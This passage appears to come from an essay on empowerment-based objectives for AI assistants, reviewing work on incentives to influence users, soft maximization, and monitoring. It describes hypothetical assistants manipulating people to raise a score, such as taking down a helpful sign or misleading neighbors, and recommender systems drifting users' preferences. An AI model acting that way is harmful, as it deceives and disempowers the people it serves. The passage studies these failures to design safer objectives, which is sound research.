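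For an assistant, the delicate part would be the person's way of acting. The assistant would need a model of how the person would have acted without its influence. Unlike a frozen model, this model could follow changes that would have happened anyway, such as the person learning the panel through practice. But Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't determine how the person would have acted, except for effects one step ahead, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

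Removing an incentive to change something also doesn't protect it from side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, since even random recommendations caused some. Suppose the only place for a fifth button on the panel is where the sign hangs. With the person's behavior marked as delicate, the assistant expects the new button to raise individual power by 0.32 bits. It takes down the sign to make room. The person now has to guess among five buttons and drops from 2 bits to −2.32.

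The designer could mark only some behavior as delicate, for example beliefs about other people but not knowledge of the panel. The assistant would then get credit for explaining the buttons but not for misleading the neighbors at the well. This selectivity is probably the method's most useful feature for assistance, although the designer still has to decide what counts as teaching and what counts as manipulation.

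Carroll and colleagues looked for an objective that would automatically separate acceptable influence from unwanted influence. They compared eight and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals allows influence only if every version of the person that could result would prefer the assistant's policy to having no assistant. In many of their examples, the only policy that passes this test is to do nothing. A goal-agnostic counterpart could require that no listed goal become harder to attain. It would permit explaining the panel and forbid removing the sign, but it would also forbid a repair that made three doors reliable and a fourth slightly less so. Heitzig and Potham mention a looser constraint, under which the assistant pursues some other objective but must not let people's long-term power fall. They note that this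 may be impossible to satisfy.

Another remedy is soft maximization, in which the assistant doesn't always take the highest-scoring action. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 formula, the probability of an action is proportional to 2^(β_r Q), where Q is its score in bits and β_r sets how strongly the assistant maximizes. If taking down the sign scores 2 bits more than leaving it up, and those are the only choices, the assistant takes it down 80% of the time with β_r = 1 and 99.9% of the time with β_r = 5. Lowering β_r makes this harmful act less likely, but it also makes a useful repair worth 2 bits less likely by the same amount.

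The last option is to use the score only for monitoring, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend for their own estimate from interaction logs. But the assistant then needs another objective, which may create its own incentives to influence people. The choice of score still matters, because a monitor based on effective empowerment would report the missing sign as an improvement.

Monitoring can turn into training if developers keep the versions of an assistant that score best and discard the rest. Farquhar and colleagues included this kind of selection in their simulation, periodically replacing the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful. They had to correct the score used in that step to remove the incentive to shift users' preferences.
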